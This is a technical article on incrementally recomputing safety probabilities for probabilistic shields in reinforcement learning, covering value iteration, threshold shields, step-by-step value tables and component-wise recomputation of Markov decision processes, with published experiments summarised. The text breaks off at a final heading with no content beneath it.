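# Incremental verification of Markov decision processes for probabilistic shields

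## Safety probabilities, shields and why they are recomputed

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards and learns to choose the actions that led to higher rewards. Its errors can cause collisions in a warehouse or in the air. A shield is a component that prevents the agent from choosing dangerous actions, both during and after training. For each action, a probabilistic shield calculates the highest achievable probability of staying safe afterwards, and it blocks the action if that probability is below a threshold.

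These probabilities come from a model of the environment. If the model's transition probabilities are estimated from data, each new batch of data changes them, and the safety probabilities change too. The safety probabilities then have to be recomputed, usually for a model that differs only slightly from the last one. Incremental verification reuses the parts of the earlier computation that still hold.

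### Models, policies and safety probabilities

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy picks an action in every state; verification papers also call it an adversary, strategy or scheduler. The model graph records which transitions have non-zero probability, but not the probabilities themselves. Changing an estimate from 0.96 to 0.94 therefore leaves the graph the same, but if the agent sees a transition that the model had ruled out, the graph gains an edge.

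In a small example MDP, a robot starts in a corridor, where its only action, "on", takes it to a ledge. On the ledge it can either dash or creep. Dashing brings it to its dock with probability 0.8 and drops it into a pit with probability 0.2. Creeping brings it to the dock with probability 0.35, back to the corridor with probability 0.6 and into the pit with probability 0.05. The dock and the pit are final states, which the robot never leaves. The pit is the only bad state.

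The maximal safety probability of a state is the highest probability, over all policies, of never entering a bad state from there. Verification tools more often work with the minimal probability of reaching a bad state, which is one minus the maximal safety probability. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in a 2011 tutorial, *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, that some policy always achieves this minimum by choosing actions based only on the current state, without randomising. A table with one action per state is therefore enough to describe the safest behaviour.

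Many shields look only a limited number of steps ahead. The h-step safety probability is the highest probability of avoiding bad states for the next h steps. Without a horizon, a shield can block nearly everything, because an accident with a tiny chance at every step will eventually happen with probability one. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, November 2025) gives this reason for the limit and suggests taking h from the mission time, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

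The last quantity is the action value, the safety probability after taking a given action once and acting as safely as possible from then on. With V for the safety probabilities of the states, it is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

With a horizon of h steps, the V on the right is the safety probability for the h − 1 steps that remain.

### The Bellman equation for safety

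The maximal safety probabilities satisfy one equation per state:

V(s) = 0 if s is bad, and otherwise V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the actions a available in s.

Other values also satisfy these equations. For any model, V = 0 everywhere is a solution. In the robot's case, the dock's equation is just V(dock) = V(dock), so we get a solution by giving the dock any value d between 0 and 1 and the corridor and the ledge 0.875d. The safety probabilities are the greatest solution with values in [0, 1], which Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026) state in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* for the more general case of two-player games. For reachability, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) points out that the true probabilities are the least solution and that the value 1 everywhere is always a solution.

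Value iteration finds the greatest solution by approaching it from above. It first sets every good state to 1 and every bad state to 0. It then repeats the Bellman update, which recalculates each state's value from the values of its successors under the best action, until the values hardly change. The starting values are at least as high as any solution. The update preserves order, so if one set of values is at least as high as another before the update, it still is afterwards. The update also leaves solutions unchanged, so the values never fall below any solution. Their limit is itself a solution, so it is the greatest one.

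For the robot, with the dock at 1 and the pit at 0 throughout, the numbers are:

| Updates | Corridor | Dash | Creep | Ledge (the better of the two) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | | | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 0.902 | 0.8 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
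| limit | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The third update, for instance, gives creeping the value 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.35 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.92. After h updates from this start, the values in the row are exactly the h-step safety probabilities, so the robot on the ledge can survive three steps with probability 0.92.

The common rule is to stop the iteration once no value changes by more than some small ε, but Forejt and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee an error below ε. In their example, a run with ε = 0.001 stops after 23 updates and is still off by about 0.0015. With ε = 0.01, the robot's iteration stops after nine updates with the corridor at 0.891, which is 0.016 too high. The ledge is then at 0.885, so a shield that requires 0.88 would let the robot walk on from the corridor, although the true value is 0.875. For a shield, the direction of the error matters more than its size,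 and an iteration that comes down from 1 and stops early overstates safety.

A cold start begins from 1 (or 0, for reachability), while a warm start begins from the values computed for the previous model. The order argument above does not directly apply to a warm start, because the old values may not lie above the new solution.

### What the model graph settles without arithmetic

The model graph alone determines which states have a safety probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0. Forejt and colleagues describe the procedure for finding them, called graph precomputation. To find the states with probability 1, the procedure marks the bad states, then repeatedly marks any state where every action has at least one possible successor that is already marked. When no more states can be marked, each unmarked state has an action that surely leads to unmarked states, so a policy can stay in unmarked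 states forever and the safety probability is 1. To find the states with probability 0, the procedure starts from the marked states and repeatedly unmarks any state with an action that might lead to an unmarked one. States still marked at the end have safety probability 0, provided that bad states cannot be left.

In the robot's model, the robot risks falling into the pit from the ledge, where both dashing and creeping can end in the pit, and from the corridor, which leads to the ledge. At the dock it can avoid the pit, so the minimum probability of falling is 0. Falling is not certain from the ledge, because dashing may reach the dock, or from the corridor, because the robot may get to the dock through the ledge. The pit itself has probability 1, so only the ledge and the corridor need numerical computation.

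The second benefit is a unique solution, which matters for reuse. Forejt and colleagues state that the Bellman equations for minimal reachability have only one solution once the states whose minimal reachability is 0 are fixed at that value. For safety, this means setting the dry states to 1. In the robot's model, doing so removes the free choice of d and leaves 0.875 as the only possible value for the ledge.

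The spurious solutions come from end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which some policy can keep the process forever. The dock with its single action is an end component. If the corridor had an extra action, "wait", that left the robot where it is, the corridor would be one too. Its true safety probability would be 1, since the robot could wait forever, but its equation would hold for every value from 0.875 to 1. An iteration that starts from unsuitable values can therefore get stuck at a spurious solution.

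A strongly connected component (SCC) is a maximal set of states in which every state can reach every other. A run that leaves an SCC can't return, because otherwise the states it visited outside would belong to the SCC too. The corridor and the ledge form an SCC, because "on" leads from one to the other and creeping may lead back. They are not an end component, because every action on the ledge may take the robot out of the pair. End components affect whether the computed values are correct, while SCCs give an order for computing them, since the values in an SCC depend only on that SCC and those downstream.

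### The threshold shield

A threshold shield has one parameter, the tolerated risk θ. It allows action a in state s when

Q(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.

Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition in terms of risk. They call an action safe if, after it, the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a limit ε. With θ = 0.15 and no horizon, the robot on the ledge may creep (safety probability 0.875) but not dash (0.8). With θ = 0.1 it may do neither, and the shield needs a fallback. The survey mentions taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser version of the safest-action rule, allowing every action whose value is within a margin κ of the best.

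The shield applies θ to each action separately and assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, so the risk of a whole run can exceed θ. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of four steps in which action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, with 0.1 as the limit. At each step the shield can allow B, because the agent could still choose A from then on. An agent that takes B all four times ends in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both keep every policy below the risk limit and leave unchanged every policy that was already below it. The shield has information only about the path the agent took, while the overall risk also depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere. They propose shields that take the history into account.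 The threshold shield remains popular because it is simple and needs only a table of action values.

A recomputation must get the action values right, and these can change even when the state values don't. Suppose a state s has two actions, "cross", which is safe with probability 0.96, and "detour", which is safe with probability 0.97. If θ is 0.05, the shield requires 0.95 and allows both. Suppose also that the 0.96 comes from 100 crossings, of which 96 were safe. If only 92 of the next 100 are safe, the total is 188 out of 200, and the estimate for "cross" falls to 0.94, below the required 0.95.

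| | Before | After | Shield's decision after the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action value of "cross" | 0.96 | 0.94 | block |
| Action value of "detour" | 0.97 | 0.97 | allow |
| Value of state s | 0.97 | 0.97 | |

The value of s is the larger of its two action values, which is 0.97 both before and after the change. A program that compared only old and new state values would find no difference and keep the old shield, with "cross" still on the list. But this change does not affect the values of the states that lead to s, because they depend on s only through its value, so the new data change only one entry in the table.

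### Where probabilistic shields come from

The first shields for reinforcement learning allowed an action only if the agent could avoid bad states with certainty from then on. When outcomes depend on chance, this rule can block nearly every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (CONCUR 2020, invited paper). They computed the shields with a model checker, a program that calculates safety probabilities from a formal model.

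Their rule compares an action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state, rather than with a fixed threshold. For a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows an action when δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. In the example, "detour" at first has a risk of 0.03 and "cross" a risk of 0.04, so the ratio of the two is 0.75. After the update the ratio is 0.5, so a shield with δ = 0.6 would switch from allowing "cross" to blocking it, as the threshold shield does. But the relative rule could also start blocking "cross" if "detour" became safer while the risk of "cross" stayed the same. With a fixed threshold, a change in one action's risk never affects whether another action is allowed, except in states where the fallback applies.

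The experiments used the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse with fork-lifts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the preprint of that work, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) describe watching the ghosts in small mazes, counting how often each ghost took each turn, and dividing by the totals to get probabilities. They then left out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots PAC-MAN had already eaten. For one maze this cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The model checker Storm could handle the reduced model with a horizon of ten steps and a separate small computation for each decision.

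In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, though its average score rose from −129 to 340 with it. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep PAC-MAN from being surrounded. Computing the shield for that maze took 269,426 calls to the model checker and 19,941 seconds (about five and a half hours) on a single processor core.

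Jansen and colleagues did this computation once. They watched the ghosts until they were confident that more data would make little difference, built the shield, and then trained the agent. They stored the action values in a lookup table, so changing δ during training required no new computation, although changing the ghosts' probabilities would have.

By the 2025 survey, researchers had applied shielding to robotics and autonomous driving, and Könighofer and colleagues write that the best shielding methods handle environments with billions of states. In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers a package among buildings in a side wind. The shield has a horizon of 20 steps and tolerates a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. There were fewer collisions when the shield tolerated less risk. Agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with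 zero tolerance.

According to the survey, a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model, and learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one as long as the shield's restrictions stay fixed. A wrong probability in the model therefore gives a wrong shield. Repeatedly re-estimating the probabilities helps correct such errors, but it also changes the restrictions, so the convergence result no longer applies. A new shield may block an action that the agent has learned to rely on.

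### The loop, and what one round costs

If nobody has good probabilities in advance, the system has to estimate them from the agent's own experience, and building the shield becomes a loop. The agent acts under the current shield while the system counts the transitions it sees. After a while, the system uses the counts to update its probability estimates. Some methods keep an interval around each probability instead of a single number, which gives an interval MDP. The system then recomputes the safety probabilities and action values and replaces the shield. Brorholt and colleagues run such a loop and identify updating the model and shield as its most computationally intensive operations.

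One recomputation has four costs.

1. Building the model. The tool turns counts, or a description in a modelling language, into an explicit list of states and transitions with their probabilities. If only the probabilities have changed, the list has the same entries as before with different numbers in them.
2. Graph precomputation. This depends on nothing but the model graph, so for an unchanged graph it returns the answer it returned last time.
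3. Numerical iteration. Every Bellman update goes through all the transitions whose states still lack an exact value. With a fixed horizon there are h updates, and Könighofer and colleagues give the running time as linear in the number of states, actions and steps. Without a horizon, nobody knows the number of updates beforehand.
4. Rebuilding the action table. For each state and action the tool computes Q(s, a) from the final values and compares it with 1 − θ. This is about as much work as one more Bellman update.

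The running time of the numerical iteration depends less on the size of the model than one might expect. Forejt and colleagues timed value iteration on standard verification models, using a 2.53 GHz machine and stopping when no value changed by more than 10⁻⁶. The models describe systems such as communication protocols rather than shields, but the computation is of the same kind.

| Model and property | States | Updates | Seconds |
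| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| csma, "some before" | 1,460,287 | 59 | 0.25 |
| wlan, "collisions" | 1,591,710 | 825 | 2.34 |
| firewire, "deadline" | 530,965 | 621 | 5.74 |
| consensus, "disagree" | 166,016 | 90,861 | 637.6 |

Consensus, the smallest model in the table, took over two thousand times as long as csma, the fastest, which has nearly nine times as many states. Most of the difference comes from the number of updates. Forejt and colleagues roughly halved the time for consensus, to 336.5 seconds, by letting each state use the newest values of its successors within the same pass (Gauss-Seidel iteration), but this still took 45,432 passes. A better starting point could save at most a quarter of a second on a model like csma, but it could save minutes in every round of the loop on one like consensus if it skipped most of the repeated updates, which take nearly all the time.

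## Recomputing a shield with a fixed look-ahead

A better starting point doesn't help a shield that looks only h steps ahead, because the h-step safety probabilities are the values after exactly h Bellman updates from a cold start. Starting from other values computes a different quantity.

Suppose the robot's shield uses h = 3, so the stored values are 0.95 for the corridor and 0.92 for the ledge. If the program started from these and ran three more updates on the same model, it would get the six-step values, which are 0.902 for both states. If the model had changed in between, the result would be the best probability of surviving three steps in the new model followed by three steps in the old one, but the shield needs the probability for three steps in the new model alone. Each further round adds another h steps, so the error grows.

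The program can stop before reaching h and still get the same result if an update changes no values, because later updates on the same model won't change any either. This happens when every run ends after a known number of steps.

### Reusing the whole table

The final values are useless as a starting point, but a program can reuse the old results if it has kept the k-step value of every state for each k from 0 to h. A state's k-step value depends only on its own transition probabilities and its successors' (k − 1)-step values. It can therefore change only if the state can reach a changed transition within k steps, counting the changed transition itself as a step.

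The update goes through the table row by row:

1. List the changed states, meaning those with at least one action whose probabilities differ from the old model's.
2. In row 1, recompute the value of every changed state. Overwrite the old entries and note which ones differ from before.
3. In each row k from 2 to h, recompute the changed states again, together with every state that has a successor whose entry in row k − 1 has just changed. Overwrite and note as before.
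4. Recompute the h-step action values for the actions whose probabilities changed and for those that can lead to a state whose entry in row h − 1 changed. Compare them with the threshold.

The resulting table is the same as a full recomputation would produce, because the inputs to every skipped entry have not changed. Changes often stop spreading early. For example, if new data raise the robot's chance of surviving a dash from 0.8 to 0.85, creeping is still the better action in every row, so no state value changes. The program recomputes the ledge once per row and corrects one action value.

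Keeping the table takes more memory than computing from scratch. The table holds h values per state, while a computation from scratch needs only the current row and the previous one. With h = 100, the table for 2,000 states holds 200,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes at eight bytes each. For a million states it takes 800 megabytes, compared with 16 for a computation from scratch.

The time the table saves depends mostly on h. The figures below are upper limits on how many entries one changed cell can affect, on a road where the agent can only move forward and in a grid where it can move to any neighbouring cell.

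| Model | Entries affected, h = 10 | Entries affected, h = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-way road of 100 cells, change at cell 50 | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 3,775 of 10,000 (38%) |
| Grid of 20 × 20 cells, change in a corner | 220 of 4,000 (5.5%) | 32,400 of 40,000 (81%) |

In the grid, no cell is more than 38 moves from any other, so from row 39 on, one change can affect every state. On the road, a change never affects the cells after it.

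Reusing earlier results saves no work if every state has changed. This can happen after a long batch of data, or when a single estimate is used in many states. Jansen and colleagues learned the probability of each turn a ghost might take, given its surroundings and the rough direction of PAC-MAN, and used the same probabilities in every matching position. One new estimate for a ghost therefore changes transitions throughout the model. The program would then have to recompute the whole table in addition to doing the bookkeeping that reuse requires.

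Their method does allow a coarser kind of reuse. They computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results, so new data about one ghost wouldn't require recomputing the risks from the others. But the combined result can be wrong, because if PAC-MAN has to go left to escape one ghost and right to escape another, each risk on its own may be zero even though he can't avoid both.

Jansen and colleagues saved memory by computing each decision separately, but this repeated work on states shared by several decisions. Cleaveland (2023) described the same repetition in *Model Checking MC/MDP for Many Initial States*, a thread on the mailing list of the model checker PRISM. He was running one check per initial state and asked whether PRISM could store and reuse the values for T − 1 steps. The developers, Gethin Norman and Dave Parker, replied that a single run can give the results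 for all states and that PRISM can write them to a file. This removes the repetition across initial states but yields only one row of the table. Collecting every row this way would take one run per row. For h = 100, that is 5,050 updates, compared with 100 for a loop that keeps each row as it goes, so anyone who wants the table is better off programming the loop themselves.

### How far the values can move

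If the probabilities have barely changed, whether it is safe to skip the recomputation depends on how much a small change in the model can affect the values.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. When the estimate for "cross" fell from 0.96 to 0.94, its distribution changed by 0.02. If η is the largest such change over all states and actions, then no h-step value changes by more than h·η.

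To see why, let E(k) be the largest change in any k-step value. E(0) is 0, because the starting values are the same for both models. A k-step action value is a weighted average of (k − 1)-step values, and it can change for two reasons. The values themselves may change, which contributes at most E(k − 1). The weights may change too, and because the values lie between 0 and 1, this contributes at most η. Choosing the best action can't make the largest change any larger. So

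E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + η, and therefore E(h) ≤ h·η.

The same bound holds for the h-step action values.

With h = 100 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.1, twice a risk threshold of θ = 0.05. An action whose computed safety probability was 1 before the update could now have a safety probability of 0.9, below the 0.95 the shield requires. A drop nearly this large can occur. If a state's only action was certain to be safe and now fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the state's 100-step safety probability drops from 1 to 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 0.905.

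Making η that small is also hard. If an action has n earlier observations and the next batch adds m, its estimated distribution can move by as much as m/(n + m). Guaranteeing in advance that it moves by no more than 0.001 requires at least 999 earlier observations for every new one.

The bound is smaller when the look-ahead is shorter or when runs can take only a few changed transitions. With h = 10 and the same η, the values move by at most 0.01. If no run can take more than m changed transitions within h steps, the values move by at most m·η. A single changed cell on a one-way road therefore moves them by at most 0.001, however long the road is.

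The bound also applies to the gap between the estimated model and the real environment, with η as the largest estimation error. One reason Jansen and colleagues give for using a finite look-ahead is that the errors of a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

### A shield that changes while the agent learns

Brorholt and colleagues implement the whole loop. Their program is given the model graph but none of the transition probabilities. It can't place the agent in a chosen state, so all the data come from ordinary episodes that begin in the initial state. By default, the program re-estimates the transition probabilities as intervals every 1,000 episodes. PRISM then computes the 100-step safety probabilities, assuming the worst case within those intervals. The new shield allows actions with a risk of at most 0.05, or the safest ones if none qualifies.

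The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of future reward for each state and action. On 5% of its steps it takes a random action, even if the shield would block it. Without this exception, a cautious shield can remain cautious indefinitely, because it blocks actions for lack of data and the agent then never collects that data. When Brorholt and colleagues limited the random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

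| Environment | States | Task and danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a passing plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal; slips towards it are likelier nearby |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, then follow it for 100 steps |
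| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it |

The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many accidents during training as an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. The difference from unshielded learning was greatest in the gravity environment. There, the unshielded agent's final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes because the rewards near the well outweighed the training penalty for crashing. The final policy crashed in 3.9% of episodes with the default adaptive shield and 4.5% with the oracle. The adaptive shield was more restrictive than the oracle. The agent earned a reward of 8.27 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.86 with the oracle and 30.35 without a shield.

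The first update changed the shield most. Before it, almost no action was safe enough for the default shield, which relied on its fallback. After it, the reward dropped for a while in antlion, sinkholes and gravity because the agent suddenly had different actions to choose from. Averaged over all states and actions, the estimated model also moved much further towards the true one in this update than in later ones. Reuse therefore helps little in the first round and more in later ones, although a small average change can still include a large change for some states or actions.

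The estimators suit the table update in that they treat each state and action separately, so a pair that the agent hasn't tried since the last update keeps the same estimate. In antlion, agents under interval-based shields kept to a few narrow paths, and most of the new data would fall there. But the value of any state from which the agent can reach those paths may change.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the number of episodes between updates. Each cell gives the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

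| Environment | Every 250 | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

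In crossroads the delay made no difference. Elsewhere no setting was best throughout, and frequent updates often did harm. In antlion, updating every 250 or 500 episodes produced agents that earned negative rewards and had more accidents. An effect that Brorholt and colleagues describe for aircraft may explain this. The agent settles early on a mediocre route, which looks safe because the data are plentiful there, and the shield then keeps the agent on it. Earlier updates would make this more likely. So even if recomputation took no time, updating the shield as often as possible would not necessarily be best.

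The paper gives no running times for the model and shield updates, its most computationally intensive operations. It also doesn't mention reusing results from earlier rounds. In its algorithm, the step that builds a shield takes only the new model, the safety requirement and the shield's parameters as inputs.

For models this small, the arithmetic can hardly be the slowest part. A 100-step computation for gravity recalculates at most 200,000 state values. In the timings by Forejt and colleagues, the consensus model ran at roughly 24 million state values per second on hardware from around 2011. At that rate, gravity would take under a hundredth of a second. Interval models need more work per value, but starting PRISM and building the model probably take longer than the iteration, so keeping a table of old values would save little time here.

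### When the danger lies beyond the look-ahead

The choice of h had a much larger effect than the update delay in two of the environments.

| Look-ahead h | Crossroads: reward; unsafe | Gravity: reward; unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57; 40.1% | 22.16; 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57; 40.1% | 19.36; 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0.0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
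| 150 | 5.12; 0.0% | 3.81; 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12; 0.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

In gravity, a longer look-ahead gradually increased safety and reduced reward. In aircraft, where episodes end after 20 steps, nothing changed from h = 25 onwards. A program that stopped as soon as an update left every value unchanged would do about 20 updates there, however large h was.

In Crossroads, the agent took the risky road at every tested look-ahead up to 75, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly, the same share as without a shield. At look-aheads of 100 and above, it took the safe road and had no accidents.

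The danger must lie mostly near the end of the risky road. If the 40.1% risk were spread evenly over 100 steps, the risk within the first 12 would be about 6%, and a shield with h = 12 and a limit of 5% would have blocked the road at the start. Even with h = 75, the computed risk was at most 5%. By the time the last stretch came within the look-ahead, the agent was committed to the road and had no safer action left, so the fallback had to let it continue.

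No fixed h protects against this in general. A look-ahead of 100 works here because the roads are 100 steps long, but it could fail on a road of 200 steps. The unbounded safety probability has no such cut-off. Measured from the junction in crossroads, it would be about 0.6 for the risky road and 1 for the safe one, so the shield would block the risky road in time.

The unbounded safety probability is often zero where danger never ends, though, so it is most useful where the agent can reach lasting safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes reaching a target state part of the requirement. Its shield uses the probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues based their shield on this one. The equations are the same as before, except that the value of each target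 state is fixed at 1. A run that avoids danger forever but never reaches a target counts as a failure. If the robot has a "wait" action in the corridor, its maximal safety probability there is 1, but its probability of docking safely is still 0.875.

Galesloot and colleagues used the model checker Storm to compute such a shield for a version of PAC-MAN with 118,000 states, two ghosts and a goal to reach. They allowed a risk of 0.01, worked from fixed sets of recorded data, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. For every data set size, the average over the worst ten runs with the shield was better than the average over all runs without it.

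Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also don't use a fixed look-ahead. They calculate an upper bound on the unbounded risk from known transition probabilities and build their shield from that bound. Their shield gives the agent a larger set of states and actions to learn about, which may slow its learning.

For unbounded probabilities, a program can also start the iteration from the old values, because these probabilities are defined as solutions of an equation, not by a fixed number of updates. The iteration may finish early if the old values are already close, provided that it converges to the right solution.

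## Recomputing only the parts of the model that a change can affect

A state's unbounded safety probability, like its h-step one, can change only if the agent can reach a changed transition from that state. But unbounded values have no rows, so a program can't follow the change from one row to the next. When states form a loop, the value of each depends on the values of the others, so the program has to solve each strongly connected component (SCC) as a whole.

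### Solving one SCC at a time

In *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu use strongly connected components (SCCs) to limit recomputation to the changed parts of the model and everything upstream of them. The first run, before any change, has three steps.

1. Merge each end component into a single state.
2. Split the model into SCCs. Tarjan's algorithm, a standard graph search, does this in time proportional to the size of the model.
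3. Solve the SCCs in reverse topological order, so that each SCC comes after every SCC it leads to. When the program reaches an SCC, all the outside values it needs are final. It runs value iteration on the states of that SCC alone and never comes back to them.

Merging end components removes spurious solutions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this step for the maximum probability of reaching a target. All states in an end component have the same maximum probability, because the agent can reach the best exit from any of them. If the robot may wait in the corridor, merging deletes the waiting loop and leaves 0.875 as the only solution for the probability of docking. For the maximum safety probability, graph precomputation removes spurious solutions by assigning the value 1 to all states in end components without bad states.

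Planning researchers call the third step topological value iteration. Ordinary value iteration updates every state in every pass, so it keeps recalculating upstream values while the values they depend on are still changing. In a model without loops, updating the states in the right order takes only one update per state. In *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014), Dai, Mausam and colleagues tested topological value iteration on random models of 100,000 states in 100 layers, with no way back to an earlier layer. It was six times as fast as ordinary value iteration. PRISM offers the method as an option. According to *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)* (2020), it also works for two-player games and for value iteration with bounds. The proof relies on precise solutions for the SCCs solved earlier, since an error in one SCC carries over to those upstream.

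### Marking the affected SCCs

When the estimates change, the program goes through the SCCs once more in the same order.

1. It marks an SCC if one of its states has a changed distribution, or if one of its states has a successor in an SCC that already has a mark.
2. It keeps the old values in all unmarked SCCs.
3. It solves the marked SCCs again, in order, starting each from 0.

Suppose the robot begins in a yard, where it can drive freely, and then passes through a one-way door into the corridor. The yard is one SCC, the corridor and the ledge together are another, and the dock and the pit are each their own SCC. New data about the yard require recomputing only the yard, so the corridor and the ledge keep their value of 0.875. New data about creeping require recomputing the corridor and the ledge, and also the yard, because it leads into the corridor.

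The method restarts the iteration in each marked SCC from 0 (or from 1 for safety values), which is a cold start. It reuses results only from unmarked SCCs and discards the old values of marked ones. Recomputing an SCC therefore takes about as long after a tiny change as after a large one, but the method avoids the correctness problems of a warm start.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that the model graph stays the same, so no probability may change to or from 0. Otherwise the stored SCCs could be wrong. For example, the yard, the corridor and the ledge would become a single SCC if the robot turned out to be able to go back through the one-way door. The assumption holds in the loop of Brorholt and colleagues, whose program has the model graph from the start. It fails if a program builds the graph from observed transitions and the agent then sees a new transition. A 2012 method by Forejt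 and colleagues, which reuses the old policy, allows such changes to the graph.

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) addresses the case where it is known where the environment has changed but there are no new estimates yet. It applies to systems with continuous states and a fixed policy. The method starts from a certificate, a function that is at most 1 in the initial states, high in the unsafe ones, and decreases on average with each step. These properties ensure that the probability of the function ever reaching a level L is at most 1/L. If the function is at least L throughout the changed region, the system enters that region with probability at most 1/L, whatever happens inside. The old guarantee ρ then becomes the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/L. In the paper's example, a robot's guarantee for getting from one room to another fell from 0.88 to 0.70 after an obstacle appeared in a third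 room. Computing the new guarantee took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate. The result is only a lower bound, but it may be enough for the system to keep operating while new data come in.

### Skipping SCCs whose inputs hardly moved

A mark means only that the values in an SCC may have changed. Before solving a marked SCC, the program checks whether any of its distributions or any successor values outside it have changed. If none have, it keeps the old values. For example, if dashing again improves from 0.8 to 0.85, the program marks the corridor, the ledge and the yard. It solves the corridor and the ledge again and gets the same 0.875 as before, so it keeps the yard's old values without solving it again.

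Kwiatkowska and colleagues also allow small differences. They show that if an SCC's own distributions are unchanged and all its successor values changed by less than ε, its own values also changed by less than ε (Lemma 4.1). They prove this for a state with two successors and generalise from there.

It also follows from looking at one policy at a time. Under a fixed policy, the agent either stays in the SCC forever or leaves it through one of the successor states. The safety probability is the chance of staying plus, for each successor, the chance of leaving through it times its value. These chances add up to 1, and they are the same as before because no distribution in the SCC changed. The safety probability therefore changes by less than ε under every policy, including the best one.

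A changed distribution inside the SCC can change a state's value by more than the probability moved, because the agent may loop back and use that distribution many times. If 0.01 of the probability of creeping moves from the pit to the dock, the ledge's value rises from 0.875 to 0.9, an increase 2.5 times the probability moved.

The lemma covers a single update, but errors can accumulate over many. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and the values downstream of an SCC fall by 0.9·10⁻⁶ at every update. Each change from the previous update is below ε, so the program skips the SCC every time. After 10,000 updates, the downstream values have fallen by 0.009, but the SCC still has its original values. The true value of an action stored as 0.955 could then be 0.946, and a shield that requires 0.95 would wrongly allow the action. With 1,000 episodes between updates, the default of Brorholt and colleagues, this would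 take ten million episodes. A program that updates after every observation would reach this error much sooner.

To keep the error from growing with the number of updates, the program can store the successor values it used when it last solved each SCC and compare the current values with those. The error can still grow by up to ε with each SCC in a chain, because the successor values may themselves be slightly out of date. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a chain of 1,000 SCCs, the error is at most 0.001.

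A shield can also treat rises and falls in successor values differently. If these values have only risen since the last computation, the old values are too low. Keeping them makes the shield stricter than necessary but doesn't let a dangerous action through.

### How much time this saves

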